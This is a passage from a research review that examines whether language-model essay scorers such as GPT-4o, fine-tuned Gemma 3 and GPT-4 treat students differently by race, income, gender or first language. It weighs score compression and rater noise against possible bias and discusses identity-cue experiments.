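Comparing essays with the same human score would help decide between the explanations. If GPT-4o's average score for essays that humans scored 4 were about the same for Black, white and Asian American students, and likewise for essays that humans scored 3 or 5, the first explanation would be much more likely. The table of score counts in the news article cannot be used for this comparison because it combines all the students.

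Noise in the human scores further weakens the case for compression. Zhang, Badola and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses*, cite a QWK of 0.745 between PERSUADE's two human raters. If this is the reliability of the published scores, a slope of 0.6 against those scores corresponds to about 0.8 against true scores, and the expected extra loss falls from 0.24 points to 0.12. The published scores are probably somewhat more reliable than that, since two people scored each essay and the corpus makers resolved disagreements, so the expected extra loss is likely between 0.12 and 0.24 points. Compression almost certainly accounts for part of the Asian American loss, but the published averages cannot show that it accounts for all of it.

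### GPT-4o with examples and score percentages

The Learning Agency's study, by Burleigh and colleagues, also used GPT-4o but put sample essays and score percentages in the prompt. The model's scores averaged 3.10 on the roughly 5,200 unpublished essays from ASAP 2.0, close to the human average. It still gave more 3s and 4s than the human raters did, and no 6s.

Most of the study's figures are Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The researchers treated a d of 0.5 or more as practically important.

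| Groups compared | d in GPT-4o's scores |
|---|---|
| Black/African American and Asian/Pacific Islander | 0.714 |
| Economically disadvantaged and other students | 0.375 |
| English language learners and other students | 0.337 |
| Boys and girls | 0.078 |

Race and ethnicity together accounted for 2.4% of the variation in GPT-4o's scores. Among racial groups, only the gap between Black and Asian students reached 0.5.

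The 0.714 is the gap between GPT-4o's scores for Black and Asian students. Like the other figures, it is not an error gap, and the human scores show a similar difference. In the PERSUADE essays that Badola and colleagues used, which answer the same kind of source-based question, the human averages and standard deviations imply a d of about 0.6. GPT-4o's figure may be slightly larger because it widened the gap or because the two sets of essays differ. Its scores may also contain less random noise than the human scores, which would make the same difference in quality produce a larger d.

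In the study's appendix, the researchers came closer to measuring error by testing whether GPT-4o's average score for each group differed from the human average on the same essays. The difference was not statistically significant for Asian/Pacific Islander students or for American Indian and Alaska Native students. It was significant but "small or negligible" for every other group, and the researchers concluded that bias was minimal.

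That conclusion depends heavily on the cut-off of 0.5. A difference of 0.3 standard deviations would count as small in this study, but it is at least twice the threshold at which ETS starts to investigate. The extra loss that Johnson and Zhang found would also count as small.

The lack of a significant difference for Asian students does not rule out a relative disadvantage either. GPT-4o's average score of 3.10 is a little above the human average of about 2.9 on PERSUADE's source-based essays. If the human average in the ASAP 2.0 test set was similar, GPT-4o must have scored most groups slightly higher than the human raters did. If it raised those groups' scores by 0.2 points but left Asian students' scores unchanged, the error gap would be 0.2 points, the same as in the ETS study. Compression could easily cause this, since Asian students' human average is already close to the middle scores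 that GPT-4o tends to give.

### What the two studies show about examples

The studies differ in much more than their prompts, so comparing them does not show that sample essays removed GPT-4o's bias against Asian American students.

| | Johnson and Zhang | Burleigh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Type of essay | Independent | Based on source texts |
| Sample essays in the prompt | None | One for each score |
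| Score percentages in the prompt | No | Yes |
| Share of essays with a human 6 | 5.6% | About 0.6% |
| Number of 6s from GPT-4o | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o's average | 2.8, against a human 3.7 | 3.10, close to the human average |
| Main comparison by race | Average loss in each group | Gaps between groups in GPT-4o's own scores |

The type of essay may matter as much as the prompt. Asian American students' human scores averaged 4.3 on PERSUADE's independent essays but only 3.20 on the source-based training essays. A scorer that is harsh on the best essays therefore has far more opportunity to lower these students' scores on the independent essays. Withholding every 6 also lowers few scores in ASAP 2.0, where only about 32 of the 5,200 essays would have one. The prompt stated that just 0.61% of essays get a 6, which may have made GPT-4o less likely to give any.

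The examples and percentages together probably helped bring GPT-4o's average score into line with the human average, because a model given the frequency of each score can avoid scoring essays a whole point too low. But they could do this without making the model better at distinguishing an essay that deserves a 4 from one that deserves a 5. The study also cannot separate the effect of the examples from that of the percentages.

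Other evidence suggests that neither method is a dependable fix. Plasencia-Calaña gave GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, two sample essays for each score and told it to think step by step. QWK improved on 10 of the 15 PERSUADE topics, but the average rose only from 0.47 to 0.49. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had three newer models mark British psychology coursework out of 100. Telling the models what percentage of work received each grade reduced the average error of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash by about half a mark. It did not make GPT-5.4 more accurate, and it lowered that model's marks, which were already too low, by another 0.9 on average.

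The Hechinger Report suggested that a prompt telling the model to give more 6s might make it fairer to Asian Americans. Corsi and colleagues tried a similar prompt, which explicitly told models not to cluster marks in the middle of the scale. It improved none of the three models and made Claude less accurate. Neither GPT-4o study had one model score the same essays with and without examples and then compared the change in each group's errors, which would directly test whether examples reduce the racial gap.

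### Income, gender and English learner status

There is less evidence on income and gender than on race. In the Learning Agency study, the gender gap in GPT-4o's scores was tiny and the income gap was moderate at most. The researchers report that both resembled the gaps in the human scores. Because the standard for "small" was so loose, this resemblance makes a large error gap unlikely but does not rule out one that ETS would want to investigate.

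Plasencia-Calaña's results for GPT-4o-mini are more detailed but hard to interpret. She measures equalised odds, where 0 means no difference between two groups. For boys and girls she reports values for six scores on nine topics, and 51 of the 54 are 0.15 or lower. The largest, 0.33, is for essays about distance learning with a score of 1. The values for a score of 6 are all exactly zero, but the model hardly ever gives a 6 to a boy or a girl, so the zeros are expected and are little evidence of whether it treats the best writers fairly.

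The largest values that she mentions for other groups are:

- 0.25 for economically disadvantaged students, at a score of 4 on the topic "Seeking multiple opinions"
- 0.28 for white students compared with everyone else, at a score of 2
- 0.40 for English language learners, at a score of 2 on "Seeking multiple opinions"

On the topic "Seeking multiple opinions", a simple program given only the writers' demographic details predicted the human scores with a QWK of 0.81, compared with less than 0.4 on most other topics. If group membership almost determines the score, there must be very few essays from some groups at some scores, and rates based on so few essays can differ widely by chance. Plasencia-Calaña does not give margins of error. Her measure also reacts to compression, so even a reliable difference would not show that GPT-4o-mini responded to a student's background.

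In the GPT-3.5 study, the model was more likely to give the wrong score to an English learner than to another student, but its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out in the averages. In the PERSUADE sample, its average was 2.90 for English learners, against a human average of 2.82, and 3.40 for other students, against 3.43. The gap of 0.11 points favours English learners and is about what mild compression would produce. The model agreed less closely with human raters on English learners' essays, with weighted kappas (a measure similar to QWK) of 0.40 and 0.43 in two collections, compared with 0.51 and 0.52 for other students. Human raters agreed with each other about equally well on both groups, so the lower kappas are unlikely to be only because English learners' essays are harder to score.

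### Earlier scorers that favoured Asian students

Some older scoring programs made the opposite error with Asian students. A 2012 study found that ETS's e-rater, which was based on hand-chosen features of the writing, tended to score TOEFL essays by test-takers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher than human raters did. One possible reason, according to The Hechinger Report, is that some of them had memorised well-structured paragraphs. Unlike human raters, e-rater did not detect when these were off-topic.

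The same article cites a scorer from a 2021 US government competition that gave Asian Americans higher scores than humans did. *Automated Scoring for Reading Comprehension via In-context BERT Tuning* (Fernandez, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) describes this system, which won a grand prize. The team fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on about 18,000 human-scored answers to each of 20 reading questions. The system's average QWK was 0.841, compared with 0.878 between two human raters.

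This is weak evidence of favouritism towards Asian Americans. Fernandez and colleagues say their system tended to overestimate scores for every group except Pacific Islander and American Indian pupils in grade 4. They illustrate this with a single question answered by pupils in two grades, and they describe the errors as modest. The answers were also very short, averaging 19 words in grade 4 and 37 in grade 8, and the team corrected the spelling before scoring because the rubric required raters to ignore misspellings. A system that judges whether a sentence answers a question about a story may behave quite differently from one that judges a 400-word argument.

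More recently, Badola and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 10,875 of PERSUADE's source-based essays and tested it on about 2,000 others. It scored every group slightly higher than human raters did. The standardised mean difference was 0.146 for white students, 0.148 for Black students, 0.163 for Asian students, 0.169 for Hispanic students and 0.178 for all others. The groups therefore differed by at most about 0.03 standard deviations, much less than the Asian American penalty in the GPT-4o study. However, the test included only 98 essays by Asian students, so a gap of 0.1 could have gone unnoticed.

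Badola and colleagues attribute the slightly better results for white students to their larger share of the training essays (47%). The paper's own figures barely support this explanation, because Black students wrote only 17% of the training essays and had almost the same standardised difference.

### Models from 2026

These comparisons by race, income and gender include no models newer than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Tests of newer models provide more information about compression and harshness in scoring, which affect how to interpret any future group comparison.

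Recent models still compress marks. In March 2026, Corsi and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. Even with the most accurate of 27 prompts for each model, the slopes were only 0.25 to 0.30. The models' combined marks averaged 11.6 above the human mark for work that humans had marked below 50, and 11.9 below it for first-class work (70 or more).

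With slopes this low, compression alone could produce a large error gap between groups. Suppose the human marks of two groups of students average 65 and 60. A model with a slope of 0.27 that treated both groups alike would seem to penalise the stronger group by about 3.7 marks relative to the weaker one. Disagreement between human markers inflates this estimate. If two markers' scores had a correlation of 0.7, well within the range that earlier British studies found, the expected gap would be nearer 3.1 marks. A gap of that size between Asian and white students would therefore not, by itself, be evidence of racial bias.

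Checking one model's marks against another's would not reveal the problem, because all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, whereas independent errors would have coincided on only about 19%. The models' marks were also related to 20 of the 33 writing features that Corsi and colleagues measured, such as vocabulary and sentence structure, while the human marks were related to five. This could put groups with different writing styles at a disadvantage, although the researchers compared universities rather than demographic groups.

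Harshness varies greatly even among recent models. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average, although their scores correlated about equally well with the human ones. Changing from one version of a model to the next shifted the average score by up to 133 points. Because a pass mark's effect on each group depends on how harsh the scorer is, a software update could change which students pass.

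## Machine and human scores compared by first language

Because the American school collections do not record first language, comparisons by first language rely on tests of English as a foreign language. The largest comparison, which Gayed reported in July 2026, used a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 to score all 12,100 TOEFL11 essays. Among essays that human raters had placed in the same band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian languages. This could be bias, but the bands are so broad that the essays may also have differed in quality.

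### A fine-tuned Gemma 3 and 11 first languages

Gayed fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 with low-rank adaptation, a low-compute method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of new ones. The 480 training essays answered two TOEFL questions, one about cooperation and one about choosing a subject to study. None of TOEFL11's eight topics appeared in the training data. The model scored each essay in half-point steps, and Gayed converted these scores to the low, medium and high bands in the public data.

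The model assigned the same band as the raters to 77.8% of the essays, with a QWK of 0.702. GPT-3, scoring the same collection without examples, reached only 0.388 in an earlier study that Gayed cites. Agreement varied little across the eight topics, with a QWK between 0.677 and 0.730 on each.

The model was also within one band of the raters on 99.98% of the essays. This figure means almost nothing on a three-band scale, because a program that rated every essay medium would score 100%. That program would match the raters exactly on 54.3% of the essays, which is a better baseline for the model's 77.8% exact agreement. The model was two bands off on only two essays, and the public text of both breaks off mid-sentence. The raters may have read a longer version or marked the writers down for not finishing.

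Most of the model's errors moved essays towards the middle. It raised 42.3% of the low-band essays to medium and lowered 27.0% of the high-band essays to medium.

### The gap between European and East Asian languages

Gayed grouped French, German, Italian and Spanish as European languages and Chinese, Japanese and Korean as East Asian ones. The model's average score was higher for the European group in every band, by 0.21 points among low essays, 0.33 among medium ones and 0.30 among high ones. All three differences were statistically significant.

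These gaps are smaller than one half-point step, but they affect many writers near the edge of a band. Human raters placed 321 essays from the European group in the low band, and the model agreed on 48.3% of them. It agreed on 66.0% of the 500 low-band essays from the East Asian group. The model placed nearly all the others in the medium band, so it scored about half of the European group's low-band essays and a third of the East Asian group's higher than the raters did.

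In the high band, the model's errors could only lower an essay. Weighting Gayed's results for each language by its number of essays shows that the model lowered about 44% of the East Asian group's high-band essays to medium, compared with 21% of the European group's. Accuracy alone would be confusing, because the model is more accurate for East Asian writers in the low band and less accurate for them in the high band. Both results occur because the model gives these writers relatively lower scores.

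Gayed also calculated an offset for each language, which is the average difference, in standard deviations, between the model's score for an essay and its average score for all essays in the same human band. A positive offset means that the model scored the group's essays higher, on average, than other essays in their bands.

| First language | Essays in the high band | Offset | Agreement on medium essays | Agreement on high essays | Training essays |
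|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | +0.55 | 63.6% | 85.6% | 26 |
| French | 41.8% | +0.32 | 76.4% | 79.3% | 23 |
| Hindi | 58.4% | +0.29 | 79.3% | 79.8% | 13 |
| Spanish | 41.6% | +0.11 | 84.2% | 75.1% | 52 |
| Turkish | 35.8% | −0.01 | 86.7% | 74.4% | 9 |
| Italian | 28.5% | −0.01 | 83.9% | 70.6% | 5 |
| Telugu | 31.5% | −0.10 | 89.2% | 68.6% | 7 |
| Chinese | 25.0% | −0.23 | 89.4% | 57.5% | 83 |
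| Arabic | 18.1% | −0.24 | 89.8% | 59.3% | 30 |
| Japanese | 17.1% | −0.34 | 91.9% | 51.6% | 50 |
| Korean | 23.0% | −0.34 | 88.5% | 57.7% | 56 |

The languages came in nearly the same order in every band. Rank correlations between bands ranged from 0.88 to 0.96, where 1 means an identical order, so random error is unlikely to explain the order.

The mix of languages in the 480 training essays does not seem to explain the differences in offset. If the model scored familiar kinds of writing more generously, languages with more training essays should have higher offsets, but Gayed found a correlation of −0.43, which is in the opposite direction and not statistically significant. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote almost the same number of training essays but had offsets of −0.34 and +0.11. Chinese speakers wrote the most and had a negative offset.

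This makes a simple effect of familiarity unlikely, although with only 11 languages the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.82 to +0.23. The check also covers only the number of training essays in each language group, not the scores they received. If the raters had been too strict with Korean speakers, the model could have learned the same strictness from 56 essays as easily as from 83. Testing for that would require an independent set of scores for the training essays.

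### What the broad bands can hide

The medium band contains essays with human scores of 2.5, 3 and 3.5. Suppose most German speakers' medium essays had a 3.5 and most Japanese speakers' had a 2.5. An accurate model would then score the German speakers' essays higher. This would look like favouritism in the public data, because all the essays have the same label. Gayed acknowledges that real differences in quality within the bands could explain the offsets, and that the data cannot be used to tell these differences from bias.

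Some difference of this kind is almost certain, because a group with many high scores will usually also have more essays near the top of the medium band and more 5s in the high band. If each group's scores follow a bell curve that matches its shares of low, medium and high essays, the German speakers' medium essays would score about a quarter of a point higher on average than the Japanese speakers'.

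If differences within the bands cause the offsets, languages with a larger share of high-band essays should have higher offsets. Gayed's figures make it possible to check this by ranking the 11 languages on both measures. No language's two ranks differ by more than one and a half places, and the squared differences add up to 9. The rank correlation is therefore

1 − (6 × 9) ÷ (11 × 120) = 0.96

A division between Europe and East Asia does not explain the offsets for Hindi, Italian and Arabic. Hindi is not a European language, yet its offset of +0.29 is close to that of French. This would be expected if the offset follows the group's level, because 58.4% of the Hindi speakers' essays are in the high band. Italian is European, but its offset is almost zero, the same as that of Turkish, and a fairly small share of its essays are in the high band. Arabic is not East Asian, but its offset is nearly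 the same as that of Chinese, and only 18.1% of its essays are in the high band.

A straight line fitted to the 11 languages accounts for about three-quarters of the difference in average offset between the European and East Asian groups. French and Italian are above the line, while Korean and Hindi are below it.

A high correlation also doesn't rule out bias. Speakers of languages very different from English may find English harder to learn and may use more unfamiliar phrasing. A model that unfairly penalised such phrasing would then have the lowest offsets for groups with few high-band essays, as an accurate model would.

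The size of the gap provides a further test. The bell curves above give an expected average for each language in each band, which can be combined by region. The middle column of the next table shows the gap that would appear if a model reproduced the raters' original half-point scores exactly. The last column adds noise in the human scores, assuming a reliability of 0.8 within each group. This noise makes the stronger group look favoured at equal human scores.

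| Human band | Gap in the model's scores | Expected from broad bands | Expected from broad bands and rater noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

On these assumptions, an unbiased model would produce about three-quarters of the observed gap in the high band, half in the medium band and less than half in the low band, leaving between 0.07 and 0.17 points unexplained. If the model compressed its scores, the unexplained part would be larger, because compression shrinks all the differences between scores. Noisier human scores would explain more of the gap, but their reliability would have to fall to about 0.3, which is very low for trained raters, to explain all of it in the medium band.

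This calculation is rough, because the real scores may not follow bell curves and the true reliability is unknown. It still suggests that the broad bands explain the order of the languages better than they explain the full size of the gap. Some bias against East Asian writers is plausible, but it is probably much smaller than the 0.2 to 0.3 points in the headline result.

### Data that would settle the question

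Gayed names two kinds of data that could distinguish bias from real differences in quality. The first is ETS's original scores for the TOEFL11 essays, which would show whether the German speakers' medium essays really received more scores of 3.5. The second is an independent rating of a sample of the essays, ideally by several raters. Neither would reveal a prejudice that the raters share.

A partial test that needs no new ratings is to number the bands 1, 2 and 3, subtract the human band from the model's band for each essay, and average the differences for each language. An accurate model would have an average difference close to zero for every group, even if one group's essays were nearer the top of each band. Compression would make the stronger groups look underscored. If the European group still had a higher average difference than the other groups, this would be fairly good evidence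 that the model favoured it relative to the human raters.

The published tables almost allow this test, but they give only the number of errors on medium essays for each language, not how many were upward or downward. Depending on the split, the model could have favoured the European group over the East Asian group by as much as 0.16 bands or disadvantaged it by as much as 0.09. It more likely favoured the European group, because it gave that group's medium essays higher scores, so more of its errors there were probably upward. Publishing the direction of these errors would narrow the range considerably.

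Correcting each language's scores by its offset would be risky until the cause of the offset is clear. If the offset reflects essay quality, the correction would take points from German speakers who had earned them.

### Another fine-tuned model that favoured German speakers

Gayed's result has a partial precedent in *Enhancing GPT-based automated essay scoring* (2025), by Liu, Qi and Lu. According to Gayed, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 2,640 TOEFL11 essays by speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish, then tested it on another 880, 220 from each language. The model gave all four groups higher average scores than the human raters did. The gap was largest for German speakers, with a standardised mean difference of +0.29, almost twice the looser ETS threshold of 0.15. The model met ETS's reliability thresholds only for Spanish speakers.

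Gayed has three criticisms of this study:

- It covers only four of the 11 languages, and some combinations of language and level have very few essays. Only four of the German speakers' essays were in the low band, for example, and the model raised all of them to medium.
- The training and test essays came from the same collection, topics and language groups. The results may therefore partly reflect which essays happened to be in the training set, and they do not show how the model would treat unfamiliar topics or groups.
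- The comparisons of agreement mix essays from different levels. Liu, Qi and Lu themselves attributed the low agreement for Chinese speakers to their larger share of low-level essays.

The third criticism barely weakens the result for German speakers, because it concerns agreement rather than average error. A standardised mean difference does not depend on where essays fall within a band in the way that Gayed's offsets do. German speakers are also the strongest of the four groups in TOEFL11, so compression should have lowered their scores relative to the other groups' scores. Their relatively generous scores are therefore harder to dismiss as an artefact than their +0.55 offset in the Gemma study.

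Gayed argues that two models from different companies are unlikely to share a quirk, so features of the German speakers' writing may be responsible. That is reasonable, but both studies compare the models with the same human scores. If ETS's raters were slightly too strict with German speakers, any fairer model would seem to favour them.

### The opposite result from e-rater

E-rater, ETS's older system, showed a bias in the opposite direction. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) compared it with human raters and, as The Hechinger Report noted, found that it inflated the TOEFL scores of some East Asian groups. This suggests that unfamiliar phrasing does not always lower a machine's scores. The direction of a bias may depend on the scorer. A program that counts features of good organisation can give a memorised paragraph a higher score,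 while a model sensitive to natural phrasing might give it a lower one.

The e-rater and Gemma results are hard to contrast directly because the e-rater result compares average machine and human scores for whole groups, whereas Gayed compares essays in the same human band. In TOEFL11, Chinese and Korean speakers have fewer high-band essays than the average group. An unbiased scorer that compressed the scale would overscore such groups on average, as e-rater did, and would also give them lower scores than stronger groups within each band, as Gemma did.

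Compression may not fully explain e-rater's results, since The Hechinger Report's suggestion about memorised essays is also plausible. A good test would run both scorers on the same essays and compare their average errors for each first language. Without such a test, the two studies are only weak evidence that older and newer scorers have opposite biases.

### Two studies that balanced the groups

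Both compression and noise in the human scores create false gaps mainly when groups differ in average level. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing essays so that every language has a similar mix of levels. Two studies did this, and neither found a consistent difference in average error.

Yancey, LaFlair and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, in *Rating Short L2 Essays on the CEFR Scale with GPT-4*. The researchers worked for Duolingo and used essays from its English test, which gives people five minutes to write. Human raters placed each essay at one of the six levels of the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most proficient users. The sample covered speakers of Arabic, Bengali, English, Gujarati, Mandarin, Spanish and Telugu. The researchers used a simple program to estimate each essay's level, then selected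 equal numbers of essays for every combination of language, gender and estimated level.

On 2,457 essays, GPT-4's ratings were about 0.15 levels higher than the human ratings. This difference did not vary significantly by gender or first language, which makes a large gap between groups unlikely, but a small one could have gone undetected. With about 350 essays per language, if the errors had a standard deviation of 0.8 levels, the margin of error on a difference between two languages would be about 0.12 levels.

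The sample also omitted German, French, Hindi, Japanese and Korean, the five languages with the largest offsets in Gayed's study. GPT-4's result therefore does not contradict Gemma's. The two models could differ, or the offsets could largely disappear when groups are similar in level.

Agreement (QWK) varied far more than average error, from 0.89 for Spanish speakers to 0.66 for Telugu speakers. Part of the difference came from the spread of human ratings, which was narrower for Telugu speakers (a standard deviation of 1.04 levels, compared with 1.56 for Arabic speakers). QWK tends to be lower when most essays are close in quality, because there are fewer large differences to detect. After Yancey and colleagues reweighted the essays to give every language the same distribution of human ratings, GPT-4 still agreed less with human raters on essays by speakers of Mandarin, Telugu and Bengali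 than on those by Spanish speakers.

GPT-4 may have been fair to these groups on average but less accurate for individual writers. But the human ratings may also have been less reliable for these languages, and too few essays had two human ratings to check this.

The second study, published by Wilkens and colleagues in June 2026, concerns French. It tested eight designs built on CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, using essays from a test that people take for purposes such as immigration and citizenship. Like BERT, these systems cannot follow a written prompt. The researchers compared candidates by "language of use", the language they use most in daily life, which is not the same as first language. For example, a Kabyle speaker who has lived in France for years might answer "French".

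The researchers sampled their main collection to balance levels and languages of use. They measured overall score accuracy, overall score difference and conditional score difference, and none of the three showed a bias by language. These statistics also showed no such bias in the smaller collection, where each essay has at least nine raters and the human scores contain little noise.

First language seemed to matter among the 791 essays on which the two human raters had differed by two levels. In some designs it explained up to 20% of the variation in squared error and 15% of the variation in signed error. Wilkens and colleagues call these biases small, and some of the effect may be due to chance. The researchers tested each design in ten rounds, which would leave about 79 of these essays per round. With eight language groups, chance alone would explain about 9% of the variation before any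 statistical correction.

The grouping also limits what the study can show about East Asian writers. For sampling, the researchers gave English, Arabic, Spanish, French, Kabyle, Portuguese and Russian their own categories and put every other language into one. If the fairness tests used the same categories, a bonus for German speakers could offset a penalty for Japanese speakers.

Individual scoring errors suggest one way the system could be unfair. Human raters placed some essays at B1 for their fluency and sentence structure, but the system gave them an A1 because they were full of misspellings. One writer replaced "e" with "è" throughout, which a French reader could easily understand but the system could not handle. Someone who learned French mainly by speaking it might make more of these errors than someone who learned it from textbooks.

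### Separating language from content

A scorer can treat first-language features fairly only if it can limit a grammar deduction to the grammar part of the rubric. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) tested whether models can do this in *Inside the Scorer*. They altered the internal activity of 25 open-weight models as the models scored answers from a Taiwanese university English test. The models had partly separate internal patterns for criteria such as grammar, vocabulary and relevance of argument, at least on the longer tasks. But the patterns did not control separate parts of the score. When an answer had poor grammar, strengthening the "grammar" pattern changed the score only about 2% more than strengthening an unrelated pattern.

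A writer's grammatical errors might therefore lower a model's rating of the whole essay, including its argument. This evidence is indirect. The models had at most about 10 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions, and their scores typically correlated with the human scores at only 0.41. Human raters also let one criterion influence another, so a better-trained model might have learned to do the same from them.

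Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts*, approached the same problem through the essays. They told GPT-4o to score 5,875 essays by American pupils from 0 to 100 on content alone and to ignore language errors. They then made four kinds of change that were meant to keep the meaning:

- misspelled words
- Spanish nouns, such as "Tierra" for "Earth"
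- Spanish words that resemble the English ones, such as "océano" for "ocean"
- mixed phrases, such as "en la Earth"

The researchers made each change in 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the places where it was possible. They also had GPT-4o score every original essay twice to measure how much its scores varied without any change.

All 16 combinations changed the scores by a statistically significant amount. Except among the weakest quarter of essays, altered versions scored lower on average than the originals, and heavier changes generally lowered scores more. GPT-4o therefore did not fully follow the instruction to ignore language. Misspellings had the largest effect, but the comparison with Spanish nouns is uneven because any word can be misspelled, while only some words are nouns.

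Among the weakest quarter, the changes moved scores erratically, both up and down. After the researchers replaced 40% of the eligible words with similar Spanish ones, one essay fell from 45 to 0 and another rose from 15 to 60. The rises are partly due to chance, since an essay with an unusually low first score tends to score higher the next time, even if it hasn't changed. Averages hide these swings, which would matter greatly to the pupils affected.

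The experiment shows that features associated with another language can change GPT-4o's scores when the underlying essay stays the same. It can't show how much lower Spanish speakers would score in practice. No Spanish speaker wrote the altered versions, and learners rarely scatter Spanish words at random through an otherwise unchanged English essay. Meng and colleagues advise caution for this reason. The study also has no human scores for the altered essays, and a human rater might also lower the score of a heavily altered essay because it is hard to read.

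### Newer models and English learners

Tests of more recent models mostly compare English learners with other pupils. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 score 541 essays by American pupils in grades 3 and 4. The models showed smaller gaps for English language learners than PEG, a descendant of the 1966 system, did, but the gaps persisted. This comparison does not separate the pupils by first language. Huang and colleagues also cite a 2025 article by Yamashita on GPT-4o's ratings of English learners' essays as evidence of demographic bias, without naming the groups or giving the size of the effect.

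Suhan and Wolf (2026), in *A Comparative Study of the Human, Automated Scoring Model, and GPT-4 Ratings*, had GPT-4 score 1,908 answers from ETS's TOEFL Junior writing test for young learners. GPT-4's performance varied with the type of task, the version of the test and the statistic used. A gap between language groups could vary in the same way, so a single test may not be enough to show whether a model is biased.

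None of these comparisons includes a model released in 2026. Because Gayed has published the trained weights and TOEFL11 is available to researchers, others could run newer models on the same 12,100 essays and compare the offsets directly. They would still have only three broad bands of human scores to compare against, unless ETS released the original scores or someone rated the essays again.

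## Experiments that tell the model who the writer is

When a model scores language groups differently, the gap may reflect differences in the quality of their essays. Experiments with identity cues avoid this problem by keeping the essay fixed and changing only what the model is told about the writer. They also don't require human scores.

Some cues are easier to interpret than others. A label such as "The student is Black" identifies the group, while a name such as Lakisha or Emily only suggests it. The type of school a pupil attends is even less direct and usually suggests several things at once.

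### Race, class and school type

*Implicit Bias in Large Language Models* (Warr, Oster and Isaac, 2024), first released as a preprint in November 2023, describes an early experiment of this kind. The researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical passages of student writing with different descriptions of the writer's race, social class and school. Prompts that mentioned race produced higher scores than a control prompt, but the scores for "Black" and "White" did not differ significantly.

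Scores did differ significantly when the description only implied race. Mishra's post about the study, *BAIS*, describes substantial score gaps between students labelled as low-income or attending public schools and affluent students at elite private schools. Warr, Mishra and Oster add in *Racist or just biased?* that the model gave higher scores to a student described as Black but lower scores to one who "attended an inner-city school".

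The researchers interpret this as implicit racial bias, because Americans often associate inner-city schools with Black neighbourhoods. But the phrase also suggests poverty and a struggling school, and the model may have responded to those. Combining the two cues would help separate the explanations. If "inner-city school" lowers the score because it implies that the pupil is Black, the penalty should shrink when the prompt also says that the pupil is White. If the penalty stays the same, class or school quality is the likelier cause, though the penalty would be unfair either way.

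The order of the prompts also mattered. In the preprint, the researchers suggested that ChatGPT was trying to infer what the user wanted. In the published abstract, they wrote more cautiously that bias was more likely when the descriptions changed within a single chat. A teacher who pastes a whole class's essays into one chat, with a note about each pupil, could therefore see a larger effect than one who starts a new chat for each essay.

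### One word about music

Teachers rarely describe a pupil's race or class in a prompt, so the next experiment hinted at them in the writing itself. In *Gen AI is Racist. Period* (2024), Mishra, Warr and Oster used a short passage about preparing to study, with spelling mistakes. The pupil walks around to rap music in one version and classical music in the other. The prompt said that a 7th grade student had written the passage and asked for "highly personalized" feedback and a score from 0 to 100. Five models scored each version 50 times.

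All five models gave the classical version a higher average, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4 Turbo, at 1.7 points. With five comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23%. Claude's feedback was also at a higher reading level for the classical version (grade 9.2) than for the rap version (grade 8.3), a highly significant difference. The post says that every model showed the same pattern in its feedback, but its own table shows that Gemini wrote slightly more complex comments on the rap version.

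Some readers objected that classical music is a poor proxy for race. Many websites claim that it helps people think or relax, so a model could associate it with learning without any link to white people. The objection is stronger because the passage is about study habits, so a reader could regard the choice of music as part of the answer.

Warr and colleagues responded by rerunning the test with country music instead of classical, and the effect disappeared. The averages from both tests are below.

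| Model | Classical | Rap, first test | Country | Rap, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.72 | 82.52 | 82.80 | 83.10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.96 | 77.22 | 78.29 | 77.74 |
| GPT-4o | 84.70 | 83.50 | 83.90 | 85.06 |
| Claude Opus | 80.96 | 80.84 | 80.79 | 80.47 |
| Gemini | 81.43 | 81.02 | 79.76 | 81.42 |

The passage and the prompt were the same in both rap columns, so the difference between them is a rough measure of random variation. GPT-4o's average for the rap version rose by 1.56 points between the tests, more than its original gap of 1.20 between classical and rap. GPT-4 Turbo's rap average rose by 0.52, so its gap of 1.74 is harder to dismiss as noise.

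Claude's feedback favours the critics' explanation. Its reading level was almost the same for the rap version in both tests (8.32 and 8.28) and slightly higher for the country version (8.50), but it was 9.23 for the classical version. If Claude had simplified its comments for a pupil it associated with Black Americans, the country version should have been nearer to the classical one.

In their reply, Warr and colleagues cite research in which people perceived classical fans as white and upper-class and rap fans as Black or working-class. They note that country music also signals class, which complicates the comparison with rap. They also argue that the high status of Western classical music has racial roots, so a model that learns to value it may still reproduce systemic racism. This argument concerns where the association comes from and does not show that the model treats Black pupils' essays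 differently. The researchers conclude that the question is complicated.

A later version, in Warr's 2025 presentation *GenAI and Equity*, mentions the music in the prompt instead of the essay. The prompts attribute the passage to "a student who likes classical music" or to one who likes rap. The model can no longer treat the music as a study technique, but it could still associate classical music with intelligence.

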